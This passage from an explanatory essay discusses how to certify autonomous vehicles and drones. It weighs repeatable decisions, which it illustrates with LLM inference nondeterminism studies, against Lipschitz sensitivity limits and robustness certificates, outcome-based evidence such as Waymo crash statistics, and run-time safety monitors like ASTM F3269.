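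Finally, a machine can seem to vary because nobody has recorded part of its internal state. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* gives an example from language models. The standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the model's instructions. When a set of tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6 per cent of results differed between chips that would otherwise have produced the same results, and the hardware appeared to be the cause.

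The remedy is to log every input and the complete internal state. These logs can be large. A single uncompressed colour camera with a million pixels and 30 frames a second produces about 324 GB an hour, and Sparrow and colleagues warn that limits on space, weight and power will sometimes restrict recording equipment. If the decision function is repeatable, the log can be smaller, with only the initial state, the inputs and their arrival times, because a replay can regenerate the later internal states.

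### Measurements from large neural networks

Researchers have measured non-repeatable output in detail in language models, which use the same kind of arithmetic as the neural networks in vehicles. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At a "temperature" of 0, the software always picks the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random, so the same prompt should produce the same text.

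In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that a language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. The AI company gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

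The variation came mainly from the batch size, the number of requests that the server was processing together. A common explanation had been that a chip's parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order. The company showed that this was not the main cause by repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip and getting identical results each time. Some models send each token to only a few of their many sub-networks, and according to *DiFR*, the choice can also depend on what else the server is processing.

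Yuan and colleagues also varied the hardware. They ran four models under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, always taking the highest-scoring token. For one model, the standard deviation across the 12 combinations was 9 percentage points for accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems and about 9,000 tokens for answer length. Rounding can have such large effects because two tokens sometimes have nearly equal probabilities, so a tiny change can reverse their order. In one run, the model gave the word "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another, it gave "have" 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent. Gond and colleagues found that two runs of the same request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but the texts diverged quickly after the first mismatch.

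More precise arithmetic makes such flips rarer. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* compared three types of chip and found that 31 to 100 per cent of problems, depending on the model and the test, gave different outputs on at least two of them. With 32-bit arithmetic, the figure fell to 0.51 per cent or less. Reducing the error tenfold makes flips about ten times rarer, but no finite increase in precision would eliminate them, because some near-ties are always closer than the remaining error. Removing the cause requires adding the numbers in a fixed order.

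| Remedy | Repeatability afterwards | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Same order of addition for every batch size (Thinking Machines Lab) | All 1,000 answers identical | 42 s instead of 26 s for 1,000 requests to a smaller model |
| 32-bit arithmetic (Yuan and colleagues) | Up to 0.51% of problems differ between chip types | Twice as much data to read from memory |
| Same order of addition on every type of chip (*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*) | No differences in 11 of 12 comparisons, 0.08% of problems in the other | 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as the 32-bit remedy |
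| Write quickly, then recompute in a fixed order and redo any mismatch (Gond and colleagues) | Identical on one type of chip | Grows with the share of requests that need repeatability |

The overhead of ordered arithmetic depends heavily on how engineers implement it. Gond and colleagues found that when one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, an existing system slowed down all 11, and total output fell from 931 to 415 tokens a second. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the overhead of the Thinking Machines method fell from about 61.5 to 34.35 per cent after another team integrated it into its software. Checking results and redoing them when necessary adds less overhead for a chatbot, but a vehicle would have to finish the check before it acted.

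Ordinary tests may not reveal that a program responds differently to the same data. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) examined low-level chip programs written by AI agents. Of the 83 for which batch size mattered, 19 gave results for an input that depended on the other inputs in the batch. Such a program can pass a conventional correctness test because the test accepts any answer close enough to a reference. When the researchers added a check for identical results and let the agents revise their work, the share that passed rose from 67.6 to 91.9 per cent, and the programs kept 91.8 per cent of their speed advantage.

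Less evidence comes from machines that move. *Brain-Aligned Latent Actions* (2026) describes a model that converts images of robots into discrete action codes. When the model was run on two types of graphics chip, 2.5 to 8 per cent of 10,240 codes differed. *EigenAI* (2026) concludes that repeatable output requires a single chip design, although the fixed-order method in the table has since given nearly perfect agreement across three designs from one manufacturer.

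These figures are not estimates of how often a vehicle's decisions would vary. Each token that a language model writes becomes part of its input, so one changed word can redirect the rest of the answer. A vehicle can correct a small deviation because it receives new sensor data many times a second. Its computer also usually has one type of chip and serves no other users, so the designers control most of the conditions that varied in these experiments. They would still need to watch the batch size, which could change with the number of objects in view if the software processed them together.

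### Objections to strict repeatability

A repeatable vehicle can still be dangerous, because it may repeat a wrong decision every time. Certifiers can argue that repeatability makes safety tests trustworthy but does not replace them. The Civil Aviation Authority, for example, wants a drone's responses to be appropriate as well as repeatable.

Tests of a random system can be trustworthy too, if there are enough of them to estimate how often it fails and the odds of failure stay the same. A planner that draws from a known distribution can meet the second condition, but the brake assistant could not, because its error rate changed by a factor of more than a thousand from one start to another. The case for requiring repeatability is therefore much stronger when the variation is accidental than when an engineer has chosen and measured the randomness.

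Certifiers face a harder problem because identical inputs are rare. According to Sparrow and colleagues, there are too many possible combinations of inputs, memory contents and circumstances to test even a representative sample. When a repeatable vehicle passes a test, the certifier learns what it will do in one combination, which may never recur. This problem doesn't affect repairs and investigations, because they replay exact recordings. To certify behaviour on the road, the certifier also needs some assurance that similar data lead to similar decisions.

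Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same time across a whole force. Suppose a satellite positioning error reaches 500 vehicles at once. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, about five will fail. If all 500 run the same repeatable software, which has a 1 per cent chance of mishandling the error, the average is still five. But either none or all 500 will fail, and 500 stranded cars are much harder for a city to handle than five.

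The certifier can reply that randomness rarely makes failures independent. If a neural network does not recognise a new type of barrier, every vehicle that uses the network will miss it, whatever random numbers its planner draws. Operators can get real diversity by running independently developed software in different parts of the fleet. Each version can be repeatable, but must be developed and certified separately. A shared fault is also easier to correct once found, as with Waymo's update after the Phoenix collisions. But a later correction does not help when hundreds of vehicles fail within the same minute, so the objection remains serious for any large fleet with a single design.

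Randomness can also improve performance. It lets planners search large spaces quickly, and it can break deadlocks. Two identical robots that meet head-on in a corridor may keep stepping to the same side unless a random choice separates them. Randomness can also make a vehicle's moves harder for attackers to predict and exploit. For language models, *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) opposes deterministic inference in general, and Gond and colleagues accept that creative tasks benefit from variation.

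A seeded random number generator can provide most of these benefits in a repeatable machine. A planner's random points are spread just as well if an engineer can reproduce them later. Robots with different seeds will soon step to different sides, and an operator can keep the seeds secret from attackers but disclose them to investigators. This works only if the regulator counts the seed as part of "the same data", since two drones with different seeds may respond differently to the same surroundings. The certifier would also have to accept tests on a sample of seeds as evidence about the rest, a kind of statistical argument that advocates of strict repeatability hoped to avoid.

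## The case for limiting how much a small input change may alter a decision

Repeatability guarantees the same decision only when the data are identical, and on the road they nearly always differ slightly. Suppose an obstacle is 40 m ahead and a range sensor can be wrong by up to 0.5 m. If the vehicle brakes hard at a reading of 39.9 m and gently at 40.1 m, sensor noise determines how hard it brakes. The decision is in effect arbitrary, even if the program is repeatable. Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman (2012) note in *Continuity and Robustness of Programs* that, in software generally, a program may give the correct output for each individual input, yet a little noise can still change its output radically.

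The argument from noise is strongest when a small input change can switch the system between decisions with very different consequences. Chaudhuri and colleagues give the example of a program that finds the shortest route through a network. If the travel time on each of N roads changes by at most one second, the time for the best route changes by at most N seconds, but the route itself may switch to entirely different streets. This switch does little harm because the two journeys take almost equally long. Sudden hard braking in front of a lorry, however, can be dangerous.

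### Ways to state the limit

EASA's stability formula, under which an input change smaller than δ must change the output by less than ε, covers changes up to one chosen size. A Lipschitz constant, named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, covers changes of every size. A function f has the Lipschitz constant L if, for all inputs x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y|

If a function is Lipschitz continuous with constant L, its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input, so an input error of up to δ changes the output by at most Lδ. For a smooth function of one input, the smallest such L is its steepest slope. Continuity is a weaker property, which only requires the output change to shrink towards zero as the input change does. The function eˣ is continuous but can greatly amplify errors. It rises by about 2,300 when x goes from 10 to 10.1.

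Decisions such as "stop" and "continue" have no slope. For these, the useful quantity is the distance from an input to the nearest input with a different decision:

r(x) = the smallest |x − y| for which f(y) ≠ f(x)

If a vehicle stops whenever the stop line is at least 40 m away, a reading of 45 m has an r of 5 m, meaning that an error smaller than 5 m can't change the decision. At 40.1 m, r is only 0.1 m. Because r always falls to zero at the threshold, no system that uses one can meet the same minimum r above zero at every reading.

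Neural networks usually compute a score for each option and choose the highest. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that a classifier with more than one possible answer cannot itself have a Lipschitz constant, because its answer jumps, but its scores can. If the scores have the constant L, and ordinary straight-line distance measures the changes, then the decision cannot change within a distance of

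(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 × L)

If "stop" scores 3.0, "continue" scores 1.6 and L is 2, this distance is about 0.5. Researchers call it a certificate. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, states a version of the theorem for a family of distance measures. A certificate proves that a decision is stable, but the decision may still be wrong. Brau and colleagues warn that if the network is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate guarantees that it will be equally wrong about every image nearby.

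The certificate also requires a value for L. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that computing the exact constant of a neural network is NP-hard, which means that no known efficient method works for every network. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a safe upper limit, but it is often far above the true value. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a limit of 1,024, and dividing by 1,024 makes the certificates almost useless. Some designers therefore build networks in which no layer has a constant above 1, so the product cannot exceed 1 either.

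### What counts as a small change

All these definitions depend on how one measures the distance between two inputs. For a range reading this is easy, because the distance between 40 m and 41 m is 1 m. It is harder when speed is also an input, because there is no natural way to decide how many metres equal one metre per second. Chaudhuri and colleagues avoid the problem by defining a separate constant for each pair of input and output.

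Different measures can disagree about which of two changes to an image is smaller. In a greyscale image with a million pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255, brightening every pixel by one step is invisible, while turning one pixel from black to white leaves a visible dot. The largest change to any pixel is 1 for the brightening and 255 for the dot. The number of changed pixels is 1,000,000 for the brightening and 1 for the dot. The straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is 1,000 for the brightening and 255 for the dot.

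None of these measures reliably reflects what an image shows. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) compares two altered versions of a goldfinch photograph. One replaces the bird with a pineapple, and the other adds faint random noise. Both are the same straight-line distance from the original, so a network that must ignore every change of that size must also ignore the change from goldfinch to pineapple.

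Text needs another measure of input change. Brau and colleagues describe certificates for how many edits can be made to a text without changing a classifier's answer. But one edit can matter a great deal, since adding "not" to an instruction may reverse its meaning.

### Braking, and the gaps between tests

A vehicle with speed v that must stop within a distance d needs constant braking of

b = v²/(2d)

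At 15 m/s, this is 112.5 divided by the distance in metres. The slope of the formula, v²/(2d²), gives the effect of a small range error.

| Distance to the stop line | Braking needed | Change in braking per metre of range error |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 1.88 m/s² | 0.03 m/s² |
| 37.5 m | 3.00 m/s² | 0.08 m/s² |
| 15 m | 7.50 m/s² | 0.50 m/s² |

The same 1 m error changes the braking more at short range. For distances of 37.5 m or more, L is 0.08 m/s² per metre. The formula has no Lipschitz constant over the full range of distances, because its slope grows without limit as d approaches zero. But a real vehicle's braking is limited, and if its program commands at most 7.5 m/s², the output is constant below 15 m and L is 0.5 m/s² per metre over the full range. If a program instead switched from 2 to 4 m/s² of braking at 37.5 m, a range error of a centimetre near that distance could change the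 braking by 2 m/s².

A known L also makes tests more informative. Engineers can test only finitely many inputs, and software, unlike a steel beam, may behave quite differently between two tested values. *Technical Perspective*, a commentary on the work of Chaudhuri and colleagues, gives the example of a program that computes square roots. If it is right for 10, 100 and 1,000, people expect it to be right in between, but this follows only if the program behaves continuously. *Technical Perspective* argues that testing still works in practice because programmers naturally strive for continuity. That may be true of handwritten code, but it is no reason to expect the same of a trained neural network.

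Suppose engineers test a braking program every 0.5 m from 37.5 m to 60 m, which takes 46 tests. Any distance in this range is at most 0.25 m from a tested one. The correct braking can change by at most 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.02 m/s² over that gap. If the program also has an L of 0.08, its output can change by at most 0.02 m/s² as well. Its error between the tests therefore cannot exceed its largest error at the tested points by more than 0.04 m/s². In general, if f is the program, g is the correct function, e is the largest error in the tests and h is their spacing, then

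|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ e + (L_f + L_g) × h/2

*Data-Efficient System Identification via Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2024) proves the same kind of bound for neural networks that model physical systems. Halving the spacing halves the second term. If the engineers can show only that the program's L is below 0.8, the second term rises from 0.04 to 0.22 m/s². If they know nothing about L, they have no bound, and a fault that released the brakes at 41.3 m could pass all 46 tests.

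The value of L must come from a proof or from the program's design. Engineers cannot get it by measuring the slopes between tested points, because those slopes would miss a spike between those points. In work for the British nuclear industry, Bishop, Bloomfield and Cyra (*Combining Testing and Proof to Gain High Assurance in Software*, 2013) study sensors whose software converts a measurement into a reading. They first prove that the output never falls when the input rises, which is often easier than proving a value for L. The output between two tests must then lie between the two tested values, however the program works inside. If the steepest slope of the correct function is twice its average slope, 201 evenly spaced tests guarantee an error of no more than 1 per cent of the full scale.

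This method becomes impractical with many inputs. Bishop and colleagues estimate that a function that needs k tests with one input needs about (nk)ⁿ with n inputs. For k = 201, this is about 160,000 tests for two inputs and 220 million for three, although special properties of the function can reduce the number. *ModelGuard* (2021), which describes a tool for checking models against data, rejects an evenly spaced grid for the same reason. Random tests do not remove the difficulty. In *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026), the error bound for a learned controller has a statistical part, which halves when the number of samples quadruples, and a second part equal to L times the size of the remaining gaps.

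The argument from gaps is therefore very strong for a braking formula with two or three inputs, but no set of tests could cover the space of million-pixel images. For images, a certificate offers a more limited guarantee that covers only the images close to each one as it arrives. If the network's L is known, the certificate takes no more computation than the decision itself.

### Small changes that should change the decision

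The main objection to any such limit is that some small changes matter, and a decision function that ignores every small change will miss them. If a pedestrian's foot moves 20 cm, from the kerb onto the road, the camera image hardly changes, but an approaching car should respond. On a speed limit sign, a few dark pixels can distinguish a 30 from an 80.

Researchers use the term excessive invariance for a network being too insensitive to input changes that matter for its task. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found that neural networks were too insensitive to many such changes and also too sensitive to changes that did not matter. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reported that training a network to resist small perturbations could make excessive invariance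 worse.

Tramèr and colleagues gave the clearest demonstration that a network can be too insensitive to small changes, using handwritten digits. They turned a 3 into a 5 by changing just 20 pixels, and overly insensitive networks still classified it as a 3. They also examined a network that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its original, correct answer for at least 87 per cent of the standard test images, even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within this limit, trying to turn each into a different digit. In 88 per cent of cases, at least 70 per cent of the human judges agreed on a new digit. The network's answer matched the judges' for only 12 per cent of the edited images. The guarantee was mathematically valid, but it kept the network's answer the same even when an edit had changed the correct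 answer.

When changes of up to 0.4 in the computer-generated examples had altered people's answers, an ordinary network agreed with the new answer in 51 per cent of cases. Five networks designed to resist perturbations agreed in 8 to 27 per cent, although some of them were designed for smaller changes or a different distance measure.

Suppose an image is at distance 0.3 from the nearest image with a different correct answer. A network that keeps its correct answer for the first image up to a distance of 0.4 must get the second image wrong. If its designers lower the limit to 0.2, the network may still change its answer after a larger but harmless change, such as a shift in the lighting. No single limit avoids both errors, because the distance measure does not separate harmless changes from important ones.

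A change of 0.4 to every pixel is very large, and handwritten digits are much simpler than street scenes. Researchers could not yet make networks for photographs robust enough to show the effect clearly. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, later found signs of it in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour pictures of animals and vehicles. They changed each colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps, choosing the changes that would best mislead their most robust network. In a small study, people gave the original answer for only about 90 per cent of the altered pictures, because the rest no longer fitted their labels. A network with a perfect score on this test would therefore be excessively invariant.

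### The cost in accuracy

Making a network less sensitive can also make it less accurate on unaltered images. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) summarises two early explanations. Tsipras and colleagues proved that low sensitivity and accuracy inherently conflict for some kinds of data. Ilyas and colleagues attributed the conflict to features that help predict the right answer but that small perturbations can easily disturb. For example, a faint texture might distinguish two kinds of road surface in most photographs, so a network that relies on it would be more accurate but also more sensitive to small changes.

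By 2024 the problem was still far from solved. Ordinary networks were nearly 100 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10 pictures, but the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues correctly classified 74 per cent of pictures that had been slightly altered to fool it. They predicted that larger networks and more training data would raise this figure only slowly, to a limit of about 90 per cent. Matching human accuracy would take about 3,000 years of computation on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

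The loss in accuracy remained large in 2026. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 networks trained to resist perturbations with ordinary networks on unaltered images. On average, the robust networks were 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary network, depending on the benchmark. Part of this gap arose because many robust networks had older or weaker designs. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design, they were 3.5 to 17.5 points less accurate on average. The gap to the best ordinary network had narrowed over the years, but the newest robust networks in the comparison, from 2024, still trailed it by at least 6 points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

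The protection also weakens quickly as the permitted change grows. One network in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) correctly classified 92 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy fell to 86 per cent when an attacker could change each colour value by one step, to 67 per cent with four steps and to 43 per cent with eight.

Networks with a provable limit have improved as well. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built networks with up to two billion parameters and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and accuracy was still rising with size. Their best ImageNet network for small changes classified 57.0 per cent of the photographs correctly, and 41.2 per cent both correctly and with a certificate at a straight-line distance of 36/255. The best previous figures were 52.3 and 40.7 per cent. Ordinary networks reach 91 per cent without any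 guarantee. Many of the strongest use attention, a mechanism that compares every part of an input with every other part, and standard attention has no Lipschitz constant. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody had yet certified a network of this type at comparable distances.

A distance of 36/255 is also very small. Spread evenly across a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, it changes each colour value by less than a tenth of one brightness step. Noise that shifts every colour value by a single step produces a distance about ten times larger, so the certificate does not cover it, although the network may well tolerate it.

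Certificates have to cover the worst possible change, but noise rarely produces a change that bad. Brau and colleagues note that harmful perturbations are easy to compute but seldom occur by chance unless they are large. For a vehicle that nobody is attacking, a drop of several points in everyday accuracy could therefore cause more accidents than the lower sensitivity prevents. These benchmarks cannot show whether it would, because they measure misclassified pictures rather than accidents. A vehicle also captures the same pedestrian in many successive frames, so it may be able to correct a single error.

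Limiting sensitivity has much less of a downside when the inputs are a few physical quantities. The correct braking formula already has a modest L over the distances that matter, so the limit rules out faulty programs without ruling out the right one. A designer could apply a strict limit to the software that calculates braking from distances and speeds, and a looser one to the network that reads the camera. This would not help if a slight change in the image made the network miss the pedestrian, because the braking software would then receive a very different input.

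### Limiting only the harmless changes

Defenders of a limit can reply that it should apply only to input changes that don't alter the correct decision. The decision function f would have to ignore rain on the lens but still respond to a pedestrian's foot on the road. If S(x) is the set of inputs that differ from x only in ways that don't affect the correct decision, the requirement becomes f(y) = f(x) for every y in S(x). This fully answers the objection about excessive invariance, provided that someone can specify S(x).

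For most tasks that need a neural network, engineers cannot fully specify which input changes should leave the decision unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues studied distance measures that always place inputs with the same right answer closer together than inputs with different right answers. They proved that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the original task, since anyone who had one could classify a new image by finding the closest labelled example. Similarly, an engineer who could list every harmless change to every street scene would already have a perfect way to recognise pedestrians.

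Even a partial list of harmless changes is useful. Engineers know how much noise a range sensor produces, and they can safely say that slightly tilting a picture of a digit does not change which digit it is. When Tramèr and colleagues also trained their robust networks on small rotations and shifts, the networks agreed with people more often on the altered digits. The networks trained against large perturbations still did worse than an ordinary network. Such a list therefore reduces excessive invariance but does not remove the damage done by a limit that is too wide.

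Whether a change is harmless can also depend on the scene. Moving a pedestrian by 20 cm makes no difference in the middle of a wide pavement but can be decisive at the kerb. The definition used by Chaudhuri and colleagues lets an engineer require a Lipschitz constant within one region of the inputs and make no claim about the rest. The specification could set a strict limit for pedestrians more than a metre from the road and a looser one for those closer to it. Someone would have to justify each boundary, and the vehicle would have to measure the pedestrian's position well enough to know which limit applied.

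At the kerb, sensor error may be larger than the movement that matters. If the vehicle can locate a pedestrian's foot only to within 10 cm, it cannot always tell whether the pedestrian has stepped onto the road. If it braked suddenly when the foot appeared to cross the edge, noise would again determine when it braked. The vehicle can instead slow gradually as the pedestrian approaches, so that it needs only a little more braking when the foot reaches the road. It then still responds to the pedestrian, but a small error in the foot's estimated position changes its braking only slightly. This method requires an action that can vary continuously, so it is unavailable when the vehicle must either stop or continue.

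## The case for judging safety by outcomes and enforced limits

Repeatability and low sensitivity are requirements on individual decisions, but some engineers would rather regulate the results of those decisions. One approach is to judge the whole vehicle by its safety record and other evidence, without requiring its decisions to be repeatable. Another is to let the decisions of its complex software vary but add a simple monitor that takes over before the vehicle crosses a safety limit.

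### Judging the whole vehicle by its results

Supporters of judging by outcomes think that vehicles in open traffic don't behave repeatably, even when they drive safely. Suppose a vehicle travelling at 15 m/s reaches a crossing 0.2 s later than it did on an earlier run because its processor was busy. It is 3 m further back, so a pedestrian who waited last time now steps out. The vehicle brakes, the car behind changes lane, and within seconds the two runs have little in common, although both may be safe. Replaying the recorded data would show whether the software makes the same choices again, but not how often those choices hurt anyone.

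In *Certification of Highly Automated Vehicles for Use on UK Roads* (2019), Koopman, Hierons and Khastgir expected that a driverless vehicle might behave differently even in identical tests, for instance because its tasks finish in a different order. They proposed running such tests several times and analysing the results statistically. But they still wanted repeatable test tools where possible, to help engineers confirm repairs.

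Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025) argue in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, a paper for the Royal Institution of Naval Architects, that traditional assurance methods either "assume deterministic and repeatable systems" or rely heavily on human operators, and so do not suit autonomous vessels. Their main example is IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, whose drafters mostly had deterministic systems with well-understood hazards in mind. The three consultants would keep the standard's method of setting safety targets, add evidence specific to AI, and make both part of a safety case, rather than judge ships by results alone. A vessel would start under close human control in restricted conditions and gain autonomy as the evidence accumulated.

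*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), from the University of York, explains how to build such a safety case before a system enters service. Developers start with the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, and divide this into claims about the system's behaviour inside and outside its intended conditions. They identify the hazardous situations and provide evidence that they have dealt with each one.

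One of York's examples is a passenger shuttle whose cameras cannot reliably measure its distance from the footpath in strong, low sunlight. Its developers might add a different type of sensor and test the shuttle in that light. If 1 m is a safe distance, it doesn't matter whether the shuttle passes at 1.1 m on one run and 1.3 m on the next. The guidance's stages on design, hazardous failures and verification do not require decisions to be repeatable.

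The July 2026 revision mainly changed the verification stage. Developers must choose testing, mathematical proof or both, and justify the choice. If they test, they must explain why the tests sufficiently cover the safety requirements, the operating conditions and the rare but dangerous cases. Hawkins and colleagues accept that testing can never be exhaustive and that there is no accepted standard for how much is enough. A proof covers every case in a mathematical model, but the model may not match the real vehicle. The guidance assumes that "sufficiently safe" has already been defined and does not cover monitoring after the system enters service.

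Much of the test evidence would come from simulation. Under Koopman and colleagues' scheme, developers record unusual situations on the road, recreate them in a simulator and vary details such as the weather and the behaviour of other road users. The choice of scenarios should reflect how much harm each could cause as well as how often it occurs, or the tests would include very few rare fatal situations. Scoring the results is difficult because bad driving often ends without a collision, and a collision is occasionally the safest option left.

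### How far a vehicle must drive to prove its safety

Accident rates are the most direct evidence about outcomes, but they require a great deal of driving. If accidents happen independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving m miles without one is e^(−λm). To support a claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below λ, m must be large enough to bring this chance down to 0.05:

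m = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

The vehicle must therefore drive accident-free for about three times the average distance between accidents that the claim allows. The table applies this formula to Koopman and colleagues' figures for UK drivers in 2016.

| Event | Average distance between events, human drivers | Failure-free distance to show a lower rate | Failure-free distance to show less than half the rate |
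|---|---|---|---|
| Motor insurance claim | 75,000 miles | 225,000 miles | 450,000 miles |
| Accident reported to the police | 2.4 million miles | 7.2 million miles | 14.4 million miles |
| Serious injury | 12.6 million miles | 37.7 million miles | 75.5 million miles |

Deaths are rarer still. If human drivers caused one death per 100 million miles, a driverless vehicle would need 300 million miles without a death to show that it did better.

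Even a vehicle that is much safer than a human driver can fail this test by bad luck. If its true rate of serious injuries is half the human rate, it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 37.7 million miles without one. At a tenth of the human rate, the chance is 74 per cent. One serious injury raises the distance required to support the claim from 37.7 to about 60 million miles.

The calculation also assumes that the vehicle stays the same. Strictly, the count should restart after every software update, because correcting one fault can introduce another. Koopman and colleagues thought that each new build of hardware and software would need billions of highly varied miles, and concluded that road testing could not be the main evidence. Large fleets have since begun to collect miles much faster. Waymo adds about 50 million a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones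 de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that pace, 37.7 million miles take about ten weeks, but 300 million take a year and a half, and few developers would leave their software unchanged for that long.

### What the records of driverless fleets show

The published records are good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on average. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study by the IIHS, an American road safety institute funded by insurers. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate is based on about 64 crashes, which puts its true rate between about 1.0 and 1.6 with 95 per cent confidence, so the difference is unlikely to be due to luck.

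Waymo's own figures cover a longer distance, 271 million miles according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026). The company reported 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 per cent (*Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, Slashdot, 2026). This implies about 185 such crashes instead of about 1,026. Loupia adds that the difference was larger for pedestrians and cyclists.

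There is less evidence about the worst accidents. Waymo also claims 95 per cent fewer serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). At the UK rate in the table, human drivers would seriously injure someone about 22 times in 271 million miles. A 95 per cent reduction would leave about one such accident, so one more would double the total. For deaths, even 271 million miles without one would be fewer than the 300 million in the example above, and many versions of the software drove those miles.

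Comparisons of injuries per mile can also mislead. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo drives nearly half its California miles without a passenger. An empty car has nobody inside to injure, whereas a human-driven car always has at least a driver. Unless the comparison accounts for this, the driverless fleet would show fewer injuries per mile even if it crashed just as often. The IIHS result is less affected because it counts crashes.

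An average can also hide a place where the cars do badly. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception to the overall result. A hypothetical fleet could have 0.9 crashes per million miles over nine-tenths of its distance and 4.7 over the remaining tenth. Its average would be 1.28, the same as Waymo's, even though its rate in that tenth was worse than the human figure of 4.06.

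### A monitor around software that may vary

Engineers can reduce their dependence on such records by limiting what the complex software can do. In run-time assurance, a safety filter sits between the main controller and the machine, as *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains. The main controller is designed for performance, while the filter monitors the machine's state and intervenes when necessary. The classic version, called Simplex, switches to a backup controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup need not do everything the main controller does. For example, a backup that can only brake to a halt could protect a car whose main controller navigates city traffic.

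ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), or F3269, sets out this design for drones. ASTM is a standards organisation, and ASTM lists the 2021 version as active. The main controller is a "complex function", which means any component that has not gone through aviation's accepted design checks. It may use machine learning or a nondeterministic algorithm. The other parts must all pass such checks:

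- An input manager tests incoming data for errors and inconsistencies.
- A safety monitor compares the behaviour of the aircraft, or the commands of the complex function, with a trigger threshold.
- A switch connects either the complex function or a recovery function to the aircraft, never both.
- The recovery function keeps the aircraft within predefined bounds and, if possible, brings it back to normal operation, after which the monitor can return control to the complex function.

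The trigger threshold has to lie inside the bounds, because recovery takes time. Suppose a car at 15 m/s must never hit a stationary obstacle, and its backup controller brakes at 5 m/s². The car needs 22.5 m to stop. If detection and switching take 0.3 s, it travels another 4.5 m before the brakes act, and the range sensor may be wrong by 1 m. The monitor must therefore trigger at a reading of 28 m. Until then, the main controller can behave differently on every run without putting this limit at risk.

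The numbered requirements in F3269 apply to the checked parts, the connections between them and the way the designer uses the whole arrangement. None of them limits how the complex function behaves, though ASTM advises designers to test that function and not to use a monitor to make up for a poor function. The requirements do not mention repeatability either, but a regulator could demand the same response to the same data only from the monitor, switch and backup. In the car, these parts only have to compare a distance with a number and apply the brakes, so they could easily comply.

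A limit on sensitivity would also apply to the monitor, which cannot meet it at 28 m because its switch is a go/no-go decision with a threshold. This design still needs an exception, but the abrupt change happens only in a small component that engineers can analyse completely.

The protection covers only situations where the monitor can detect the danger and a recovery function can deal with it. Under F3269, the designer must identify these situations and ensure that the aircraft uses the system only in them.

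Supporters can also argue that enforced limits greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose a regulator accepts one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. Demonstrating this with 95 per cent confidence by testing the complete vehicle would take 30 million failure-free hours. But the target is also met if the main controller heads into danger at most once in 10,000 hours and the monitor and backup fail to prevent harm in at most one in 1,000 of those cases. The first figure would need 30,000 hours without an intervention, and the second 3,000 dangerous test cases without a miss, each for 95 per cent confidence. Engineers could run the test cases in a simulator. This works only if those cases resemble the dangers on the road and the monitor does not fail in the same situations as the controller.

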